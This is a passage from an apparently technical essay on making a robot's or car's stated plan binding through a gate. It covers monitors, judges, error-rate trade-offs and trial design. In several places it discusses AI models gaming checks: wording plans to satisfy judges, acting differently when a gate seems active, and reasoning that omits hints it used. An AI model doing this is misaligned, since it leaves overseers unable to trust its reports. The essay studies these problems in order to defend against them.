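A gate can refuse a plan that rules out too little. Let A be a fixed set of varied motions that the robot could make, and C(p) the set of motions that carry out plan p. The share

|A ∩ C(p)| / |A|

measures how vague the plan is. If A contains 20 motions of the watering arm, all 20 fit "look after the plants", but perhaps only two fit "pour 200 ml into the fern's pot". The designer could require a new plan whenever more than five of them fit.

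This rule doesn't ensure that the plan is specific about the right things. "Pour exactly 200 ml" rules out most motions without naming a plant, so the designer must also require fields for the object, the action and the place. A model can fill these with a safe default or a detail it can't know. Alpamayo already bases many of its texts on facts that the images don't support, and requiring more detail could make this worse. Each added condition is also another way the motion can depart from the plan, so honest models will raise more alarms.

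### Forbidding side effects that the plan doesn't mention

A plan can be specific and true and still leave out what matters. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this problem in language models that were given questions with added hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint could still look like a complete explanation.

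For a robot, the gate can compare the predicted scene after the motion with the scene before it. It accepts the motion only if

changed(m) ⊆ named(p) ∪ allowed

where changed(m) is the set of objects that motion m would affect, named(p) is the set that the plan mentions, and "allowed" lists harmless changes such as ripples in the watering can. The newspaper is in neither of the last two sets, so the gate blocks the path that would drip on it.

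The rule depends on accurate predictions and sensors. If the arm's model of the scene doesn't include drips, the prediction will show the newspaper staying dry. Training could also lead the model that writes the plans to name every object in the room each time, which would satisfy the rule but make the plans useless. The designer should limit how many objects a plan may name, and keep some effects forbidden even if the plan mentions them.

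### Fixing the plan before the motion

If the controller picks a motion first and the model then describes it as the plan, the plan will match the motion without having restricted the controller. The kitchen arm protocol guards against this with time stamps and amendment rules.

Time stamps record only the order in which outputs appear. The choice to water the cactus may be largely fixed while the network processes the camera images, before it generates the first word of the plan. The plan then appears in the log before the motion but has no influence on it. An editing test can detect this.

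### Keeping the judge independent

A judge may respond to features of the text that are unrelated to the motion. Yu and colleagues found that judges can give too much weight to the action words in a plan. If such a judge provides the reward, training will favour whatever phrasing it scores highly. The text may also be convincing but false. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how models that process images sometimes build plausible reasoning on things the image doesn't show. A judge that receives only the text and the trajectory can't detect this error.

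The gate's judge should therefore be separate from any judge used in training, and should be trained on different data with labels from a different source. If the training judge's scores keep rising but the gate judge's scores don't, the model is probably just learning to score well with the training judge. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar text. For example, Pinocchio and the Gemini model that assessed its results are separate programs, but one was trained on the other's labels.

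It also helps to remove wording that could sway the judge before it compares the plan with the motion. For example, a program can reduce "gently water the fern, which looks dry" to water(fern), so that the adverb and the reason can't influence the score. But the program may also remove something important, such as a condition that the soil must be dry, and whether the reason is true has to be checked separately.

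### Models that word their plans strategically

The mismatches researchers have found in driving models can be explained without assuming that any model was trying to pass a check. To game the check deliberately, a model would need a goal that the check obstructs, information about how the check works, and enough control over its text.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models have little control over their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had when Google released it, because the test for measuring it did not exist yet.

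A model's limited control over its long reasoning is only weak reassurance when a robot's plan is binding, because the gate typically checks just one sentence or a few labels. Choosing the words of one sentence is much easier than controlling pages of reasoning. A designer with access to the longer reasoning could keep it as separate evidence that neither the gate nor the reward uses.

Engineers can also run the same scenes with and without signs that a gate is active, then compare the plans and motions. A model that has learned to write vague plans in general should write them in both conditions, while a model that responds to the check may write them only when the gate seems to be on. Finding no difference doesn't rule out strategic behaviour, because the model may not have detected the signs or may have identified the scenes as a test. Whatever causes the vague plans, the gate should take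 its facts from sensors and never from the model's own description.

### Protecting the text on its way to the controller

The gate and the controller must use the same plan. If a fault cuts "water the fern if its soil is dry" to "water the fern" on the way to the controller, the arm will water the fern even when the soil is wet. The experiment with swapped object names in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* showed that altered text can seriously harm task performance.

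A standard protection is a message authentication code, a short value that a program computes from the plan's text and a secret key. The program that receives the plan from the model attaches the code, and the gate and controller each recompute it before they use the plan. If a word has changed, the codes don't match and the robot rejects the plan.

This works only if the controller receives the plan as text. Alpamayo's action expert reads stored representations inside the model, so the gate could hold an intact sentence while the controller acts on something else. A program could rebuild those representations from the approved sentence, much as Nguyen and colleagues did when they replaced Alpamayo's text, but this would add computing time for every plan.

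The code also can't show that the original plan was right. If someone swaps the labels on two flowerpots, the model may write a plan to water the wrong plant, and the text will pass every test for tampering. A wrong plan will also pass if an outsider gains control of the program that attaches the codes.

### Keeping alarms out of training

The simplest protection against training pressure is never to use the gate's alarms in the reward. Deciding not to use them isn't enough, because in Google's accident the penalty reached the reasoning without anyone intending it. Engineers should trace all of the reward's inputs and confirm that they include neither the alarms nor the text the alarms depend on.

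Alarms can still affect training indirectly. If the robot practises with the gate switched on, a blocked motion often means a failed task, so rewarding finished tasks also penalises alarms and encourages vague plans again. Training with the gate off avoids this, but the robot then needs the shield or a simulator to keep its mistakes harmless. Engineers create the same pressure if they compare ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms. They should choose by the quality of the motion and the detail of the plans, and use the alarm rate only to reject versions that are clearly worse.

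If engineers keep alarms out of training, the controller can't learn from the mismatches, which are the examples that could teach it to follow its plans. As a compromise, they can keep the text fixed and train only the controller on the mismatches, using a judge that the gate doesn't use. The model then can't improve its score by writing less. But if one network produces both text and motion, training the motion may still change the text. This training also makes the controller better at carrying out bad plans, so engineers should first remove the examples in which the plan was wrong.

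## Measuring whether enforcement is worth its cost

A gate is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm and delay it causes by blocking safe motions. No published trial seems to have compared accident counts for a robot with and without such a gate, so a designer has to estimate this trade-off from recorded trajectories and trials of other safety mechanisms.

### Does a mismatch predict danger?

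In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the other 74 (3%). If mismatch and danger were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand samples.

Even so, most of the mismatches were harmless. The most accurate monitor, Opus 5.5 with lane positions, raised alarms on 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones, but 14 of those 18 did depart from their plans. On this benchmark, a better judge would therefore prevent few of the needless interventions. To prevent more, the designer would need a way to tell which mismatches are dangerous.

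Nine unsafe cases is a small sample, so Yu and colleagues also ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable plans. Ten of the 15 did not match their plans, a share similar to the earlier seven of nine. This challenge set contains no safe trajectories, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The researchers compared their monitors with two that do not use the plan. SelfOracle, which they tested with two kinds of network, raises an alarm when the camera images look unusual compared with its training images. Time Headway raises an alarm when another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds.

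| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories caught (of 9) | Alarms on safe trajectories (of 91) | Challenge set caught (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect consistency check | 7 | 19 | 10 |
| Lane positions, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane positions, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, simple network | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational network | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |

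The plan-based monitors with a judge easily outperform SelfOracle and Time Headway, but these are weak baselines. Neither receives the proposed trajectory, so a car about to turn into the kerb gets the same score as one about to drive past it. The judges may have done better because they had the plan, or simply because they had the trajectory and the lane. Yu and colleagues describe the two monitors as simple reference points, partly because their simulator doesn't provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger safety monitors need. A fairer test would give the same judge the trajectory, the lane and the surrounding vehicles, but not the text, and ask it whether the motion is safe.

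### Newer monitors that ignore the plan

Researchers have recently built much stronger robot-arm monitors that don't use a stated plan. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula to the internal activity of a vision-language-action (VLA) model during successful tasks to predict how much of the task remains. While the robot works, the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted progress falls too far behind schedule.

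They compared this probe with other monitors on 600 simulated attempts, half of which failed. The table shows how likely each monitor is to score a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one. A monitor that guessed would do so 50% of the time.

| Monitor | Input | Failed attempt scored higher | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | Internal activity | 91% | 0.026 ms |
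| SAFE-MLP | Internal activity | 93% | 0.12 ms |
| FIPER (ACE) | Proposed motions | 79% | 1.1 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | Camera images | 88% | 7.3 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera images | 92% | 550 ms |

The probe needed only successful attempts for training, while SAFE-MLP and the fine-tuned Robometer also learned from failed ones. The probe's alarms often come late, though. With false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, it had caught 19% of failures by the middle of the attempt and 64% by the end. On a real arm, it was also worse than guessing at detecting spilled coffee beans, probably because a few beans barely change the camera images.

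*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor trained only on the moments before each failure, so that it would learn the warning signs. The monitor takes 0.12 milliseconds per step. On a real robot, it caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would catch about 20%.

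Other monitors use the motions themselves. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each new series of movements differs from the part of the previous series that the robot has not yet carried out, and combines this with a measure of how unusual the model's internal activity is. *ReAP* (2026) is closer to a gate because it predicts how risky the scene would look after a candidate motion. It uses neither text nor the VLA's internal activity.

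These monitors predict task failures, most of which hurt nobody, so their scores aren't comparable with the counts of unsafe trajectories in driving. A monitor of progress might also miss an arm that is smoothly and competently doing the wrong task, a mistake that a plan check could catch. But these monitors take little compute, and they work when the robot states no plan. Anyone proposing a plan check should have to show that it catches dangerous motions that these monitors miss.

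### How many needless interventions are acceptable?

Let u be the share of proposed motions that are unsafe, t the share of unsafe motions that the monitor catches, and f the share of safe motions that it blocks. The number of needless interventions for each unsafe motion caught is

N = (1 − u)f / (ut)

which is another way of writing the formula that Podolinsky and colleagues use for the chance that an alarm is correct. For the most accurate driving monitor, t is 7/9 and f is 18/91. In the benchmark, where u is 9%, N is 18/7, or about 2.6. If only one motion in 1,000 is unsafe and the error rates stay the same, N rises to about 254.

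Suppose the gate blocks N safe motions for every unsafe one. If blocking an unsafe motion prevents an average harm B and blocking a safe one causes a loss K, the gate breaks even when K = B/N and is worth using only when K is smaller.

| Unsafe motions | Needless interventions per catch (N) | Largest acceptable cost of each (K), as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 100 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 4% |
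| 1 in 1,000 | 254 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,543 | 0.04% |

The error rates probably won't stay the same on ordinary drives, where mismatches should be rarer. If 1% of ordinary trajectories departed from their plans and one in 1,000 was unsafe, the same judge would intervene needlessly about 78 times for each unsafe trajectory it caught. Nearly all of those interventions would be due to the judge's own mistakes, since a perfect judge would make only 12. A better judge could therefore help a lot on the road, even though it would make little difference in the benchmark. These figures rest on nine unsafe trajectories, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

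The break-even point helps in choosing the response. Suppose one unsafe motion in ten would lead to a crash, and stopping the car prevents it. Each catch then prevents a tenth of a crash on average. With N = 254, the gate does more harm than good if more than one needless stop in 2,540 causes an equally serious crash. Hard braking in dense traffic could plausibly cause crashes more often than that.

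Requesting another motion while the car follows its last approved trajectory is much less disruptive. Even if this prevented only half as many crashes, it would break even if one in every 5,080 needless requests caused a crash. A request that takes a tenth of a second should be far safer than that. However, if the car makes ten plans a second and 20% of safe motions are blocked, it will make two needless requests a second, so it needs spare computing power.

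Logging does not stop an unsafe motion as it happens, and someone has to review the alarms afterward. At one minute per alarm, an engineer would spend more than four hours for each unsafe motion found. That may be reasonable for a few days of testing, but a company with thousands of cars could review only a sample of its alarms.

For the kitchen arm, a needless stop might take five seconds, so 254 of them would add up to 21 minutes per unsafe motion caught. Most people would accept that delay when the arm is holding a knife, but not when it is holding a sponge. The designer could therefore let the gate stop the arm only when it is holding something dangerous. This also reduces N, because unsafe motions should be more common with dangerous objects. If one motion in 100 with a knife is unsafe, N falls to 25.

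### Delay, computing and failed tasks

A gate needs a plan to enforce, and generating one takes time. *nuReasoning* (2026) compared a driving model that generated its reasoning before planning a trajectory with a version that planned directly. The version that reasoned first took 1.7 seconds per plan and the other took 0.2 seconds, but their driving scores were almost the same (70.2 and 70.9). In *STEER* (2026), a driving model took 6.7 seconds and scored 90.8 when it had to reason every time. When it could skip the reasoning, it averaged 5.1 seconds and scored 91.2.

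How much of this delay is due to the gate depends on whether the robot would generate the text anyway. If it would, the gate adds only the time of the check. If the designer would otherwise switch the text off, enforcement accounts for all of the extra 1.5 seconds in *nuReasoning*, though a shorter format such as the executable tokens of *XCoT-VLA* would avoid most of it. Seligmann and colleagues warn that extra delay can also push a VLA into situations unlike those in its training data, which can make the robot perform worse.

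Checking the plan then takes more computing power. A probe reuses numbers that the VLA has already computed, while a judge is usually a second large model. Drawing several candidate motions for each plan, as SEAL does, adds more computation.

The best evidence on failed tasks comes from a safety layer that does not use stated plans. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, added four simple safeguards to an existing driving model, which, among other things, kept a stationary car waiting until the vehicle ahead moved off. They ran the model with and without the safeguards in the same 3,625 simulated five-second scenes. With the safeguards, the car left the road or caused a collision in 90 scenes, down from 103. The average driving score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.924, because waiting cars made less progress than the human drivers.

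This score doesn't count collisions in which the vehicle behind ran into the waiting car, which happened in 76 scenes. The simulated vehicles replay recorded drives and can't brake for the car, so a real driver would have avoided many of these collisions. Letting the car creep forward when the road was clear reduced the number to 39. With this and other improvements, including a second network trained to stay on the road, incidents fell to 45 and the score rose to 0.957.

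A disappointing first version of a gate may therefore be fixable. But the four safeguards that lowered the score in these scenes raised it from 0.921 to 0.971 on the competition's 1,000 hidden test scenes, so a single set of scenes may not show even whether safeguards help or hurt. Shu and colleagues also added six small refinements in response to particular incidents. These removed ten incidents from the scenes that prompted them but none of the 25 in other scenes. A designer who adjusts a gate after every accident in the test set could easily overestimate its benefit in the same way.

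### Does depending on text make the robot worse?

A plan is easier to enforce if the controller follows it, so a designer may want to train the robot to compute its motion from the plan's text. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives reasons to be careful about this. The study labelled 978,743 recorded robot tasks with goals, subtasks, movements and object positions, then tested what this text contributes.

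In a small experiment, a model that learned to generate all of this text before its motion succeeded on 27.2% of simulated tasks, compared with 19.0% for a model without text. Descriptions of the arm's movement alone raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points. Goals, plans and subtasks, the high-level statements that a supervisor would find easiest to read, each lowered it by about one point when used alone.

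The benefit of text didn't grow with more data. Adding one collection of labelled recordings before the main training raised success on familiar tasks by 1 point, but adding four lowered it by 3.6 points. The researchers attribute the decline to errors in the generated text that carry over into the motion that follows. They did not run the same model on the four collections without text, so some of the decline could have come from the recordings themselves.

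Their own model, ERVLA, learns from the text during training but acts without generating any. It succeeded on 86.9% of tasks in a demanding simulated test, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the text, and it kept improving with more labelled recordings. On real robots, ERVLA succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 24% for an older model that generates text before acting. The two models differ in many other ways, so generating text first can't explain the whole gap.

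The better-performing robot states no plan, so there is no plan to enforce. Zawalski and colleagues found that text helped their robot a lot, but most of that benefit may have come from training on the text. A designer could also ask ERVLA for text, since its training included examples with text. If the robot performed worse that way, the lost performance would be one disadvantage of a binding plan.

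### The trial that is missing

Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recordings, so no alarm ever changed what the car did next. They call for studies in which alarms trigger a new plan or a fallback controller. Such a trial should run the same robot, with the same model and the same shield, under four conditions:

| Condition | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Gate off | The system records the alarm and the robot continues |
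| Advisory | A supervisor receives the alarm and can stop the robot |
| Blocking | The gate blocks the motion, requests another, and hands over to the fallback controller if necessary |
| Blocking without the plan | A monitor that ignores the plan blocks motions equally often |

The fourth condition is there because any gate that stops the robot often enough will prevent some accidents just by slowing it down.

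The main outcome should be harm from every cause, including collisions that are officially someone else's fault, such as those with a waiting car. The trial should also record completed tasks, the time they took, and interventions per hour. Setting an hourly limit can reveal weak performance. *BATON* (2026) uses real drives to test predictions of when control will pass between driver and automation. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught 28% of one type of transition and only 2% of another.

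Scores that combine several outcomes need particular care. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) shows that a common driving test can misrepresent models, and proposes measuring comfort by distance travelled. Without that change, a gate might seem to improve the ride by keeping the car stationary. The paper also reports that the test software can replace a model's steering with its own, so researchers should confirm that the car carries out exactly the motions the gate approved.

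In simulation, each scene can run once under every condition that needs no human supervisor. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template in *LANTERN*. They tested a driving model with and without hazard warnings, and paired each hazardous route with an otherwise identical route without one, to detect needless braking. Normally the hazard starts when the car reaches a certain point. If the car brakes early, the hazard starts two seconds after the warning anyway, so the car can't avoid the test by stopping. A trial of a gate also needs to start the hazard even if the robot stops early.

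Rare harms require very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a gate halves the rate of harm, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about this many independent runs:

| Harm without the gate | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 |

In each case, researchers would expect about 47 harmful runs without the gate and 24 with it. They can use fewer runs by repeating the same scenes with and without the gate, if they also count the changes in both directions. For example, incidents fell from 103 to 90 in the study by Shu and colleagues. That fall would be very unlikely to be due to chance if the safeguards had prevented 13 incidents and caused none, but it could easily be luck if they had prevented 53 and caused 40.

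Testing mostly dangerous scenes also saves time, but it can miss the harm a gate does on ordinary journeys. Suppose a gate prevents 30 crashes in 1,000 hazardous scenes and causes one crash in every 10,000 ordinary ones. Researchers who tested 1,000 scenes of each type would probably see 30 crashes prevented and none caused. But if only one scene in 1,000 is hazardous on real roads, the gate would prevent 30 crashes and cause about 100 over a million scenes. To rule out a net increase in crashes with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 100,000 ordinary scenes in which the gate caused no crash.

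No one can run that many trials with a real arm and a knife. Researchers could use a blunt blade and a dummy, and count near misses, defined as the blade coming within, say, 20 centimetres of the dummy's hands. They would first have to show in simulation that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries, because an arm that freezes close to someone could raise the count without hurting them.

The researchers should decide before the trial which results would count against enforcement. The clearest would be that blocking doesn't reduce total harm, or reduces it only because the robot completes fewer tasks. If the monitor that ignores the plan prevents as much harm with the same number of interventions, the robot needs a better safety monitor rather than a binding plan. If advisory alarms work as well as blocking, the gate doesn't need to control the motors, at least where a supervisor has time to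 react. And if a robot that generates no text, protected by the same shield, is safer and more capable than the robot with the gate, the designer should leave out the stated plan.
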